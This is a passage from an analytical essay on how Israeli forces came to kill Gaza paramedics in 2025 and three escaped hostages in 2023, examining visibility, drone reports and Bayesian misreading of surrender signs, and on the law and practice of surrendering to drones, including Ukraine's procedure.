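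On 4 April, The New York Times published a video of the convoy's arrival and the shooting, taken from the phone of Refaat Radwan, one of the dead paramedics. It shows clearly marked vehicles with flashing lights and crew members in reflective clothing. Lidman (2025) observed for the Associated Press, in *Israeli probe finds ‘professional failures’ in its military’s killings*, that the medics do not appear to act threateningly. Bellingcat's *What Audio Analysis Reveals About Aid Workers Killed in Gaza* (2025) counted at least four vehicles with their emergency lights flashing. On 5 April, the army withdrew its claim about the lights and blamed inaccurate testimony from the soldiers.

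According to van der Merwe, the army later also dropped its claim that the vehicles were "uncoordinated", meaning that they had lacked permission to travel. The army first publicly declared the area a combat zone, closed to vehicles, at 8:31 that morning, more than three hours after it attacked the convoy.

The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles*, published on 20 April 2025, attributed the shooting of the ambulances to an "operational misunderstanding" by troops who believed they faced an immediate threat. According to the summary, the unit's deputy commander, who was in charge, "did not initially recognize the vehicles as ambulances" because of poor night visibility. The inquiry found professional failures, breaches of orders and incomplete reporting, but no evidence of executions and no general attempt at concealment.

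The summary also reduced the number of alleged Hamas members among the dead from nine to six, without naming them. Har-Even acknowledged that none of the 15 had been armed. Even if six of them did belong to Hamas, the soldiers did not know this when they fired, as The Jerusalem Post pointed out. Belonging to Hamas also does not show that a medic was doing anything other than medical work, and the Civil Defence is part of Gaza's Hamas-run government.

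The army first denied that the medics had given any sign. After the video appeared, it accepted that they had, but argued that its soldiers could not see the sign.

### What the drone operators told the soldiers

At 5:06, drone operators alerted the soldiers to a convoy of suspicious vehicles, according to Fabian. The IDF summary adds that surveillance reported five vehicles approaching rapidly and stopping near the troops, with passengers getting out quickly. The operators could not tell that the vehicles were ambulances, but it is unclear whether they told the soldiers this, because the IDF has not published a transcript. Telling them would have made a difference, because soldiers who hear that vehicles are unidentified have a reason to find out what they are, whereas "suspicious" suggests that someone has already assessed them.

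Almost everything in the report would be equally true of rescuers. Ambulance crews drive fast, stop beside the casualty and jump out. If Hamas reinforcements would do the same, the report should have left the soldiers as unsure as before. But they already believed that they had shot a Hamas crew and captured a survivor. According to Kershner's New York Times article *Israel’s military cites ‘professional failures’ in killings of Gaza medics*, Har-Even told reporters that the soldiers had assumed the newcomers were Hamas operatives coming to help their colleagues. The newcomers had indeed come to help the people in the first vehicle, but they were rescuers.

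This may also explain why the soldiers had let other ambulances pass. The IDF summary cites those ambulances as proof that the troops did not fire indiscriminately. Letting them pass is fair evidence of that, but it also suggests that the soldiers treated stopping beside the wreck as the hostile act, and rescuers can hardly work without stopping. The Jerusalem Post noted that the army did not explain why nobody considered that more ambulances might come for the first one.

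The drone's camera could show some things in the medics' favour. Kershner wrote that the footage the army played to reporters shows people getting out on the far side of the road and moving away from the soldiers. The convoy may not have been going particularly fast either. According to van der Merwe, the leaked documents describe it as driving slowly, and Sky News used the phone video to estimate its speed shortly before arrival at about 25 miles (40 km) an hour. The IDF nevertheless repeated in August 2026 that the soldiers had received a report of vehicles approaching "at high speed". Even without being able to see any lights, an observer would have given the soldiers a better picture by reporting which way people were walking and leaving out the word "suspicious".

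According to Earshot and Forensic Architecture's summary of a Haaretz article, the unit also knew in advance to expect more ambulances in the area, and army regulations classed the road as safe for rescue workers. If so, the soldiers gave more weight to the drone report and the faulty interrogation than to a direct warning that ambulances were coming.

No published account documents any role for AI. People operated the drone and described what they saw, and an officer on the ground decided to shoot.

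### Flashing lights through cameras and goggles

The army told reporters that the flashing lights were less visible on night-vision drones and goggles, according to Gulf Today's *Israeli probe into killings of 15 Palestinian medics in Gaza* (2025). The claim is much more convincing for the drones than for the goggles, because the two detect different kinds of radiation.

The drone had a thermal camera. These cameras usually detect wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 14 micrometres, far longer than those of red and blue light (roughly 0.63 and 0.47 micrometres), so a flashing LED produces almost no signal. An older halogen lamp emits plenty of infrared radiation, but its plastic cover absorbs most of it and changes temperature too slowly to follow the flashes, so the camera shows a steady warm patch. As one would expect, Kershner described the army's footage as blurry and said the emergency lights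 were not clearly visible in it. The operators had a good reason for not seeing the lights, but they presumably knew their camera could not show them.

Night-vision goggles amplify visible light and the near infrared. Light strikes a surface called a photocathode, which releases electrons. The electrons pass through a microchannel plate, a thin disc with millions of tiny holes, where each electron knocks loose many more. These hit a phosphor screen, which glows to form a picture much brighter than the original scene. The picture is usually in shades of green or white, so the wearer cannot tell a red lamp from a blue one. Many modern tubes respond strongly to red and more weakly to blue.

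A bright lamp makes the goggles' control circuit turn down the amplification, which darkens the rest of the scene. Newer goggles also switch the photocathode on and off rapidly to limit the overload. A glowing disc, or halo, surrounds the lamp because some electrons bounce off the front of the microchannel plate and land a short distance away. A halo 1 mm wide on an 18 mm image that covers 40 degrees would span about 2.2 degrees. At 40 m, that is a disc about 1.5 m across, which could easily hide a red crescent or lettering next to the lamp.

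The treaty annex recommends that an ambulance's lamp flash 60 to 100 times a minute, or once every 0.6 to 1 second. The goggles' phosphor fades within thousandths of a second, so the flashes don't blur together. The wearer would see a patch of glare that repeatedly swells and disappears, perhaps with the background dimming each time. Goggles can thus hide the writing on an ambulance or the people beside it, but the flashing should be one of the most conspicuous things in view.

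A soldier could also have looked without the goggles. The light that reaches an observer from a small lamp follows the inverse-square law:

illuminance = luminous intensity ÷ distance²

A modest beacon of 100 candela gives 100 ÷ 1,600 = 0.0625 lux at 40 m. That is about 300,000 times the 0.0000002 lux that the international rules for ships' lights assume a lookout can see on a dark night. *IDF says 'misunderstanding' led to killings of Gaza emergency workers*, by Loveluck, Shih and Berger, reports a similar view from military experts, who said that the goggles would probably have amplified the lights and that the red ones were probably visible to the naked eye too.

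Evidence from the scene supports them. Abed, who was lying on the ground among the soldiers as the convoy approached, says he could make out only the ambulances' lights. The soldiers had noticed the first ambulance's blinking lights an hour earlier. If they saw at the time that those lights were blue and red, somebody was looking without ordinary night-vision goggles, which do not show colour.

The deputy commander's best defence is that his view was limited. According to Fabian, the inquiry found that he could see only the fire engine, which he took for an ordinary truck, and that something prevented him from fully seeing its lights. This defence depends little on how goggles work, since an obstacle would block a lamp for the naked eye too. Even so, flashing lights on five vehicles would probably have cast a visible flicker on the ground and on one another, which goggles would have amplified.

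Har-Even's team tested this by re-enacting the scene with the same night-vision equipment. The IDF has not published the result and told Sky News only that investigators found the commander's claim about his goggles "arguable". According to Earshot and Forensic Architecture, Haaretz reported that the re-enactment showed the flashing lights would have been clearly visible from the unit's position. The leaked documents also state that investigators were "not convinced" by the commander's account, partly because the army had never come across Hamas fighters driving marked rescue vehicles to a place where they knew Israeli troops were present.

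### Distance and duration

Radwan's phone kept recording for five and a half minutes after the first shot. Earshot counted at least 844 gunshots in that time. In 789 of them (93%), it identified the crack of a supersonic bullet passing near the phone, followed by the muzzle blast. From this it concluded that the soldiers had fired these shots towards the vehicles.

The gap between the two sounds gives the distance. The bullet takes *d/v* seconds to cover the distance *d* at speed *v*, and the muzzle blast takes *d/c* seconds at the speed of sound *c*. The gap *t* is the difference between them, so:

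*d* = *vct* ÷ (*v* − *c*)

Abed had seen M16 rifles, whose bullets travel at about 925 m a second. Sound travelled at about 336 m a second in the cold air. For the first shots, the gap between the bullet's arrival and the sound of the rifle firing was about 0.075 seconds, which gives a distance of about 40 m. A later gap of 0.09 seconds gives about 47 m. Echoes from a concrete wall indicated that the soldiers stayed on a raised sandbank south-east of the vehicles for the first four minutes.

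This part of the analysis seems reliable. The method is simple, and the result is close to the army's own figure of 20 to 30 m from the road. In interviews that The Irish Times (2025) republished, Saeed al-Bardawil, a doctor whom the soldiers were also holding, supported Abed's account that the troops fired from about 50 m away. Forensic Architecture's model also shows a clear view from the sandbank to the road. But it began with terrain data at a resolution of 30 m, which the researchers refined with photographs, so it could miss a small mound in front of one man lying down. The model cannot disprove the deputy commander's account of his own view, but it makes it hard to believe that the whole unit had the same problem.

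The Jerusalem Post reported that 23 other soldiers joined in after the deputy commander opened fire. They may have taken his shots as confirmation that these were enemies, just as he had relied on the drone report. That could explain the first seconds of shooting. But at 60 to 100 flashes a minute, a beacon that kept working would have flashed at least 330 times before Radwan's video ended. Gunfire may have broken some of the lamps early on, as happened to the first ambulance, but the soldiers had several minutes to notice that nobody was shooting back. According to van der Merwe, Haaretz reported that they kept firing even though this was clear and the aid workers were shouting to identify themselves.

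The army and Earshot differ most about how the shooting ended. The army says the soldiers charged, fired for about three minutes in all, stopped when they reached the road and only then realised that the people they had shot were unarmed. According to Earshot's analysis, the soldiers advanced at a walking pace during the last minute and a half of the video and were still firing when they were among the vehicles. A phone call from another paramedic, Ashraf Abu Libda, overlapped with the video and captured 24 more shots. Eight of these had quick echoes that could only have come from the vehicles, and Earshot places one shot within 1 to 4 m of him.

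That last figure is less certain than the 40 m because it depends on exactly where Abu Libda and the ambulances were, and some of those positions come from al-Nasasra's memory. The leaked documents also refer to shots from "point-blank" range. Poor night visibility is a very weak explanation for shooting a man in a reflective uniform from a few metres away, although sound cannot establish why a soldier fired. Even a Hamas fighter would have been hors de combat if he was badly wounded.

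The army's inquiry found that the soldiers knew the pick-up was a UN vehicle and fired to make it leave, in breach of their orders. According to Loveluck and colleagues, the soldiers had by then also discovered that the people from the convoy were unarmed paramedics. If al-Nasasra is right about the time, it was also daylight. A better camera or a brighter emblem would not have saved the driver, Kamal Shahtout, who the UN believes was on his way to work.

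### The response and the criminal investigation

The army dismissed the deputy commander for his part in the shooting and for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded the commander of the brigade in charge of the operation. The Red Crescent said the inquiry's report was "full of lies" and shifted responsibility onto a personal error by a field commander (Al-Monitor, 2025). UNRWA and the Civil Defence also rejected the inquiry's claims. Jonathan Whittall, the UN humanitarian official who led the recovery of the bodies, warned that without accountability the norms that protect everyone would erode.

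Har-Even opposed criminal charges, according to The Jerusalem Post. But on 19 August 2026, in the same statement that closed the World Central Kitchen case, the IDF announced a criminal investigation by the military police because the shooting "raises a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct". This and the Hind Rajab case are the army's first criminal investigations into the conduct of troops in the Gaza war, according to *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026). In the statement, the IDF repeated the claim that six of the dead belonged to Hamas but no longer mentioned poor night visibility.

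No charges had become public by early December 2026. The inquiry collected radio recordings and the results of the re-enactment. These could show what the drone operators said and whether the lights were visible through the goggles, but the IDF says it can't give further details now that there is a criminal investigation.

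## The hostages with a white flag, Gaza, December 2023

On the morning of 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City shot and killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas. Alon Shamriz, Samer Talalka and Yotam Haim had taken off their shirts, apparently to show that they carried no explosives, and one of them held a white cloth on a stick. Poor night visibility, which the army blamed for the later shooting of the ambulances at Rafah, was not a factor on that sunny morning. Over the previous five days the hostages had shouted and written in Hebrew for help. Soldiers had noticed several of these appeals but thought they were all Hamas deceptions.

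The main official account is the IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), a summary of an inquiry by Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command. Its main facts are probably reliable, even though Finkelman was investigating troops under his own command, because it includes so much that embarrasses the army. The three men were civilians, who do not have to surrender to be immune from attack, so it hardly matters whether their white flag met the legal test for surrender.

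### Five days of calls for help

Hamas had abducted the men from two kibbutzim near Gaza on 7 October and later held them in a tunnel in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City. As Israeli troops advanced, the captors probably moved the men into a building above ground, according to a statement the IDF (2023) issued with the findings.

On 10 December, troops at the mouth of the tunnel found a note in Hebrew pleading for help and, beside it, a Hamas operative's identity card. The army examined the note but found nothing to connect it with hostages, and the troops thought Hamas had left it to draw them into an ambush. The card may have strengthened that suspicion, although one might also expect to find a guard's card where prisoners had been held.

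The same day, about 600 m away, soldiers of the Golani Brigade sent a dog with a camera on its head into a building to look for explosives. Hamas gunmen inside shot the dog and fired at the soldiers. During the battle, the soldiers' commanders heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They took the cries for an attempt to lure the soldiers further in, as had happened before, and engineers suspected that the building contained explosives. The soldiers withdrew and called in fire from helicopters and tanks. The captors died in the fighting, but the hostages survived and escaped.

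The camera kept recording after the dog died and captured Shamriz shouting "Hostages Alon and Yotam" and calling out that they were under the stairs, according to The Times of Israel's *Audio aired of hostage calling for help days before mistaken IDF killing*. The names would have been worth checking against a list of the missing, though a Hamas fighter could have known them too, but nobody had the recording. Troops returned to the site three days after the battle but at first did not search the building, Ynetnews reported, because they feared explosives and nine soldiers had been killed in an ambush the day before. Retrieving the dog was a low priority. Zitun's *Footage from fallen IDF K9 uncovers new details about hostages mistakenly killed* reports that they found the camera only on 18 December, three days after the hostages were killed.

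Soldiers had heard the cries themselves, so the army could have learned of them without the camera. Yet the inquiry found that the army had no intelligence about hostages in that building. The soldiers had apparently treated the cries as a Hamas tactic, so they had no reason to alert anyone who was looking for hostages.

Meanwhile the three men moved between empty houses, living on scraps of food and very little water. In a building about a kilometre away, they used leftover food to write "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on pieces of cloth, which they displayed outside. A drone filmed the signs on the morning of 14 December. Blue barrels stood directly below the window. Troops had found explosives in barrels of this kind elsewhere in Shejaiya, so the army marked the building as booby-trapped. According to Ynetnews, photographs of the signs reached the division, where staff reviewed and dismissed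 them.

The hostages had already left the house, so a rescue team might have found nobody there, but the signs could still have warned nearby soldiers that three Israelis were free in the area. According to a report by the public broadcaster Kan, summarised by Israel National News, the 17th Battalion relieved the battalion in the area the next morning, and nobody told its soldiers about the signs. The shooting took place at most a few hours later, 200 m from the building.

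### The first shots

At 9:42, a marksman of the 17th Battalion, in the house where his unit was stationed, saw three figures about 40 yards (37 m) away. His sight magnified four times, so they looked as large as they would at about 9 m without it. But he was looking through a narrow gap between two buildings, and a tree partly blocked his view. He fired, killing Shamriz and Talalka, and shouted "Terrorists!"

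Army video analysed by investigators shows the men standing with the white flag for 20 to 30 seconds at the spot where the marksman shot them. Accounts differ on whether he noticed the flag. Soldiers from the unit told Kan that he had not. Ynetnews reported that he had seen it but said nobody was waving it. The army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the marksman reported truthfully after firing that one of the men was holding a white flag, according to Fabian's *‘We failed in our mission,’ IDF chief acknowledges* (2023). The last two accounts date from the end of the inquiry and are probably more reliable. They also fit the army's initial finding, described in Fabian's *IDF didn't consider hostages could be walking around warzone* (2023), that the marksman believed Hamas was trying to lure the soldiers into a trap. If these accounts are right, he saw the flag but discounted it as a sign of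 surrender.

His briefing encouraged him to do so. Kan reported that commanders had told him the area contained no Israeli forces and that he could shoot at any suspicious figure there. The army had closed the area to civilians and had seen none in Shejaiya for days. According to a senior officer, the only people there in civilian clothes were Hamas operatives, who often walked unarmed between buildings where they had left weapons. Some people who seemed to be unarmed civilians had turned out to be suicide bombers.

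Senior commanders knew that there were probably hostages in the district. They had prevented strikes on places where they suspected Hamas was holding some, and had special forces on standby in case troops identified a building with hostages inside. But they had not told the front-line soldiers what to do if hostages tried to reach them on their own, as these three did.

### How the fear of a trap weakens a clear sign

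The blue barrels justified staying out of the building with the signs, but not deciding that no hostages had been there, since captors might well put explosives where they kept prisoners. Marking the building as a possible trap with possible hostages would have kept soldiers out just as effectively, and would have given the next battalion relevant information when it saw three unarmed men.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps to explain why even an obvious sign may change a suspicious soldier's mind very little:

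odds that a person is harmless, after the sign = odds before × (chance that a harmless person gives the sign ÷ chance that an attacker gives it)

In a made-up example, a soldier thinks that one in ten people who approach is harmless (odds of 1 to 9) and that 80% of harmless people would carry a white cloth. If the soldier thinks only 1% of attackers would carry one, seeing the cloth multiplies the odds by 80, and the chance that the person is harmless rises from 10% to about 90%. If the soldier thinks 40% of attackers would carry one, the cloth only doubles the odds, and the chance rises to about 18%. The cloth is equally visible in both cases, so a larger flag or a better sight would make no difference. The results differ because the soldier expects attackers to fake surrender more often in the second case.

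Soldiers can easily overestimate how often the enemy fakes appeals for help. The Golani soldiers took the three hostages' genuine cries for help to be another Hamas deception, and other troops made the same mistake about the hostages' note and signs. Anyone who heard about these incidents at the time would have concluded that Hamas was faking unusually many Hebrew appeals that week, so each mistake made the next appeal less believable.

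Some signals are also much harder to fake than others. A gunman can shout in Hebrew from behind a wall at little risk, but one who walks shirtless into the open in front of armed soldiers gives up his cover and cannot hide an explosive vest. The soldiers therefore had good reason to give the men's appearance more weight than the earlier shouts and signs. A lure endangers only people who follow it, and the marksman was in a building, where he could have kept watching or called out. Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, concluded that the men were not moving threateningly and that it would have been right to confirm who they were before firing.

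### The third man

Haim, who was wounded, ran into a nearby building. Commanders ordered the soldiers to hold their fire so that they could identify him. About fifteen minutes later, he shouted in Hebrew for help and said he was under fire. The battalion commander heard him, repeated the order and called to him in Hebrew to come towards the soldiers. Haim came out, and two soldiers shot him dead. The inquiry found that they had not heard the order because of noise from a nearby tank. Some of the soldiers were also wearing earplugs, according to Ynetnews.

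In December 2025, Israel's army radio broadcast testimony that makes the failure look worse. According to Israel National News, an officer said he had told the commander, "I think this is one of ours," because the man spoke fluent Hebrew. The commander ordered the soldiers to stop firing and be quiet, but the tank's engine kept running, and a soldier from the tank later said the noise had drowned out the order.

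By this stage at least one officer had interpreted the signs correctly, and the commander had acted on the possibility that the officer was right. But the two soldiers still thought Haim was a terrorist who had escaped, and they could easily have mistaken a man running out of the building for an attacker. The commander's call therefore put Haim in more danger than he had been in inside.

An order to hold fire protects someone only once everyone who can shoot has received it. The commander could have sent people to each firing position, or waited for each to acknowledge the order, before telling Haim to come out. Haim was wounded, which was a reason to hurry, but no published account suggests that he was threatening anyone. The army said that the orders were poor but that the commander gave them amid the noise and chaos of moving tanks. That noise was also the best reason to check that the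 soldiers had heard. A weapon that has lost its radio link presents the same problem, because it will keep acting on its last instructions whatever its commander has learned since.

### New orders and the families' criticism

Immediately after the shooting, the army warned its ground troops that they might meet hostages who had escaped or whose captors had abandoned them. It told them to look out for Hebrew speech, raised hands and clothing. Halevi later ordered commanders to give soldiers the hostages' photographs and possible locations. He also called for better communication between troops in the field and the intelligence command responsible for finding the hostages, so that soldiers would report possible traces of hostages.

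Most of these measures would help only hostages. Listening for Hebrew, for example, would not protect a Palestinian who came out with a white flag. But Halevi also told troops in Gaza two days after the shooting, in remarks that the IDF (2023) published, that they must not shoot Gazans who came out with a white flag. He told them to "take two seconds" when they saw people with raised hands and no shirts.

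Halevi said the shooting violated the rules of engagement, according to Axios' *3 hostages mistakenly killed by Israeli troops were holding white flag* (2023). If Kan's report of the marksman's briefing is correct, the soldiers had been told they could shoot anyone suspicious, despite a written rule that protected people with white flags. Roy Yellin of the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem was not surprised by the killings. In an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, he said the group had documented "countless incidents" over the years in which people who had clearly surrendered were still shot.

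The army found no malice and punished nobody at the time. Shamriz's father, Avi, said that somebody had taken the rules of engagement into his own hands, and that "it wasn't neglect, it was lawlessness" (The Times of Israel, *IDF abandoned my son on Oct 7, and murdered him*, 2023). Haim's mother, Iris, at first took the opposite view. When Halevi dismissed two officers over the World Central Kitchen strike in April 2024, she wrote to ask him to reinstate them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Is my son's blood less important?*. She said in the letter, quoted by All Israel News, that her family had not blamed the soldiers who killed her son or their commanders.

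She changed her mind about the battalion commander. In December 2025, when the army planned to make him operations officer of the Gaza Division, she demanded that it stop the appointment. She said he had ordered a ceasefire but "did not make sure that each and every soldier heard the order", according to The Times of Israel's *Families of hostages mistakenly slain by IDF decry promotion of involved commander* (2025). Shamriz's brother Jonathan told Ynetnews that the commander had "failed three times in 15 minutes". The army defended him as an upright and professional officer and said it had presented the inquiry's findings to the families and the public about two years earlier.

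### What a program would learn from these soldiers

People on the ground, not software, made the fatal decisions. The army's findings mention no target-selection program. A drone photographed the signs, but people looked at the pictures and decided that the signs were bait.

The case still matters for software because developers often train programs on human judgments. A developer might collect recordings from operations like this one and label each with what the soldiers decided at the time. The cries from the building would then count as deception, the signs as a trap and the three shirtless men as a threat. A program trained on these examples would associate appeals for help with danger, reproducing judgments that soldiers made while afraid and tired.

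More data of the same kind might not solve the problem, because soldiers discover mistakes much more often when they hold their fire than when they shoot. A false surrender is exposed when the person attacks, but soldiers who shoot someone genuinely surrendering may never find out. In Shejaiya, they had the bodies identified only because they noticed Haim's Western appearance while searching the area. If the three had been Palestinian civilians, the army might still be counting them as terrorists. The training data would therefore include most cases where soldiers mistakenly held their fire, correctly labelled, but would record many mistaken shootings as successful attacks.

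A developer could reduce this bias by using the results of later investigations as labels instead of the soldiers' decisions, but that would require armies to investigate killings when the victims are not their own citizens. Cases in which soldiers held their fire would also help. Halevi told the troops that the army already had more than a thousand captives, many of whom had presumably surrendered genuinely.

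Software might have been more useful for connecting the reports. Over five days, and within a couple of kilometres, troops came across pleas for help in Hebrew in a note, in cries and on signs. A program that matched reports by place and wording could have flagged them to the officers looking for hostages, without assessing whether anyone was a target. But soldiers would have had to report the words they had heard or read, not just that they had found another suspected trap.

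## Surrendering to a drone, from Kuwait in 1991 to Ukraine

Yotam Haim, the last of the three hostages to die in Shejaiya, could call out to soldiers close enough to hear him. A soldier who surrenders to a drone usually has nobody within earshot, because the person who decides whether to spare him may be kilometres away. Soldiers have still surrendered to drones, most often in Ukraine, where both armies watch much of the front line from the air.

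### What makes a surrender effective

The treaties barely explain how to surrender, so Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, compared them with states' military manuals and proposed a test in three stages:

1. The person must do something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight.
2. It must be reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to notice.
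3. The person must submit unconditionally to the captor's authority.

Jasutis and colleagues recommend the same test for training soldiers, but ask whether the opposing force could reasonably "discern and respond to" the offer. The addition of "respond to" matters because a drone crew may see a surrender clearly but have no obvious way to respond.

Most military manuals accept that a soldier surrenders by laying down his weapons and raising his hands, but they disagree about the white flag. According to Buchan, the French and Cameroonian manuals treat it as a sign of surrender, while the American one treats it only as a request to negotiate. An attacker generally has no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender first, and retreating does not count as surrender, so a soldier who runs from a drone is still a lawful target.

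When the attacker is absent, the sign of surrender also has to be visible on camera. Shouting is useless unless the drone carries a microphone, and a white cloth may not stand out in a thermal image. Even raised arms can be hard to see from directly overhead, because they point at the lens and look very short. Arms held out at an angle would be easier to see.

Buchan thinks it may be unreasonable to expect soldiers attacking at speed and at night to notice a surrender. But a commander who has the enemy pinned down should use any available binoculars or night-vision goggles, provided this does not compromise the operation. The crew of a drone that circles for half an hour is in much the same position as that commander, and is in no danger while it watches. Fear of a false surrender, which made the soldiers in Shejaiya so quick to shoot, is a much weaker excuse for a crew the enemy cannot reach.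 It becomes relevant again when troops have to collect the prisoner.

Submission means obeying the captor's instructions and not trying to escape. Jasutis and colleagues add that the instructions must be reasonable, so a captor cannot order prisoners into danger and then treat a refusal as a hostile act. Following a drone across open ground between two armies is dangerous, so a soldier who dives into a ditch when shells start falling has not withdrawn his surrender.

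The American manual also requires that accepting the surrender be feasible, meaning practical and safe for the force taking custody. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition because Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a fighter as soon as he has clearly expressed the intention to surrender. They quote a Harvard University manual that requires a unit to release unharmed any prisoners it cannot escort. On this view, a drone crew must hold its fire even if it cannot take the fighter prisoner.

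This seems the better reading. The American manual gives the example of anti-aircraft gunners who shoot at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before another attacks. The second crew would probably have no time to notice the surrender or stop, which is enough to excuse the attack, whether or not the aircraft could have landed to collect the gunners.

### Faylaka Island, 1991

The most famous early surrender to a drone took place in the Gulf War, if the US Navy's account is true. According to the Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* (2020), the battleship USS Missouri devastated the Iraqi defences on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, using a Pioneer to direct its guns. The Pioneer was an unarmed propeller aircraft with a wingspan of about 5 m. The battleship USS Wisconsin then flew its own Pioneer low over the island so that the Iraqis would hear its engine and realise more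 shells were coming. The Iraqis waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at the drone, and its crew asked the ship's captain what to do with the men.

The Smithsonian National Air and Space Museum describes this as the first time enemy soldiers surrendered to an unmanned aircraft, and says US ground troops captured them later. But the military writer William Arkin says in *Drone of the Day* that his book *Unmanned* has "completely debunked" the story. The Navy tells it as a comic anecdote, which is a reason for caution. The Navy also says, more believably, that people on the ground signalled to every unit's Pioneers at various times, "possibly" to surrender.

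If the Faylaka story is true, the surrender worked because a person was watching the video and could speak to the ship. The Pioneer could neither harm the Iraqis nor capture them. They needed the battleship to hold its fire until troops arrived.

In the same war, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through the Iraqi lines and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers alive. Buchan writes that some of them had tried to surrender. The US Defense Department, in a report to Congress reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, denies that any offered to surrender and argues that soldiers must communicate a surrender at a time when the enemy can receive it and act on it. If Buchan is right, the tank crews may well not have seen the men's signals during the assault.

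### The legal advice to a helicopter crew, 2007

On 22 February 2007, an American Apache helicopter with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 attacked two insurgents near Baghdad after a mortar attack. According to the military's log, later published by WikiLeaks and quoted by Common Dreams (2010), the men drove off in a dump truck, came under fire, and "came out wanting to surrender". They then got back into the truck and continued north. Headquarters cleared the crew to attack and reported a military lawyer's advice that the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". A missile missed the truck, and the men ran into a shack. The crew destroyed the shack, killing both men.

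Claude Bruderlein, a specialist in humanitarian policy at Harvard, called the advice "ridiculous" in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011). He argued that people who surrender are protected even if they cannot be captured, because otherwise an army could kill everyone it was unable to take prisoner. In his view, if the log was accurate, the crew and the officer who cleared the attack would be guilty of war crimes, but the lawyer would not.

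Adam Roberts, an Oxford professor of international relations, called the lawyer's reasoning "dogmatic and wrong". He said troops can surrender to aircraft but must do so clearly. But he added that the men probably acted unwisely if they drove off again in the same direction, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Adam Roberts comments on legality of armed forces killing surrendering targets*. The airmen might then legitimately have thought that the truck contained weapons and that the men meant to rejoin the fight.

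The lawyer's advice has some support. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach law at American military colleges, discuss the arguments in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). On the strictest view, people on the ground cannot reasonably expect an aircrew to take them into custody, so a surrender to an aircraft never has legal effect. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte prefer the more common view that the legal effect depends on the circumstances.

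American practice in Iraq also contradicted the lawyer. Six weeks earlier, two men had got out of a truck under rocket fire and surrendered to another US helicopter. Ground troops then came to detain them. The Bureau found other cases in which crews stayed overhead until troops arrived. According to an American legal handbook quoted by Channel 4, surrender "may be made by any means that communicates the intent to give up".

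Roberts's point about the truck is the best defence of the attack, and the Bureau's extract from the log omits the men's return to the truck. Driving away could count as an attempt to escape. But the log entries record no signal from the helicopter showing that the crew had understood, and men who have just come under cannon fire have good reason to leave. The lawyer's rule would also have allowed the crew to kill them if they had stayed beside the truck with their hands up. The crew had recognised the surrender and reported it, but the legal advice then removed the main reason to stop.

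The Bureau also describes a video from July 2004 in which an Apache crew fires on a man who has left his car with his hands behind his head. A drone had identified the car as a target, and troops later found weapons at the scene. The log contains no mention of the man's hands. He may well have been a fighter, but the drone had identified the car rather than him, and he had apparently stopped fighting by the time the helicopter fired.

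### The Ukrainian procedure

In Ukraine, surrendering to a drone has become an organised procedure. The Ukrainian headquarters responsible for prisoners of war runs a project called I Want to Live, which invites Russian soldiers to surrender. Its instructions, as described by Jasutis and colleagues, by Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte and in a summary of the training video on Vulners, are as follows:

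1. The soldier contacts the project by telephone, chatbot or the messaging service Telegram. Staff record his details and give him the coordinates of a meeting place.
2. He goes there and gets in touch again, or waits for a small drone with four rotors. He has to be punctual because the drone cannot stay in the air for long.
3. When he sees the drone, he looks at it and raises both hands.
4. The operator moves the drone up and down a few metres to show that he has accepted the surrender.
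5. The drone flies at walking pace towards the nearest Ukrainian troops, and the soldier follows it until they take him prisoner.
6. If the battery runs low, the drone returns to base. The soldier stays where he is, waits for a new drone and raises his hands again.

He should also wait for another drone if he loses contact with the first for any other reason. Many small drones automatically fly back to their starting point when the radio link fails. To the soldier, this looks the same as a drone leaving because its battery is low, so one rule for both makes sense.

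Some drones carry loudspeakers that play a recorded invitation to surrender. By August 2024, according to DroneXL (2024), Ukrainian forces were also using drones with microphones, which let a soldier reply. Other crews have dropped written notes. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, Russian soldier Ruslan Anitin gestured to a drone from a trench, and its crew dropped a message telling him to follow the drone.

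The procedure answers the objection that an aircraft cannot take prisoners. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte compare the drone operator to a single infantryman sent to meet a group of Russians and escort them back. They think the surrender takes effect once the surrendering soldier has come to the meeting place, raised his hands and followed the drone. The drone does not need to be armed, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic.

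From then on, Ukraine must treat him as a prisoner of war, which includes providing food and medical care. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether it would have to drop supplies to prisoners stuck between the lines, and how the operator's unit would tell other Ukrainian forces not to attack them. The second problem is probably more urgent, because a soldier waiting for a fresh drone looks like any other Russian soldier to a crew that does not know he has surrendered. The hotline gives Ukrainian forces advance notice of the time and place, but they have no such notice when a soldier surrenders on the spur of the moment.

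He may also be unable to tell whose drone he is looking at, because both armies use the same commercial models. If it is Russian, he has shown his own side that he is trying to surrender.

It is unclear how many soldiers have used the procedure. The project's spokesman said in January 2023 that it was getting 200 to 300 calls a day and had received more than 4,000 requests to surrender. Jasutis and colleagues call the project a great success, but these figures count calls and requests rather than actual surrenders. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte knew of only one confirmed surrender to a drone through the project by February 2023.

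### Captures by attack drones and ground robots

Many of the later surrenders were unplanned. In one operation, Ukraine's 127th Brigade watched and pursued a group of soldiers in a forest for several hours. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, the soldiers dropped their weapons and signalled to a drone's camera, and the drone guided them to Ukrainian lines with a torch.

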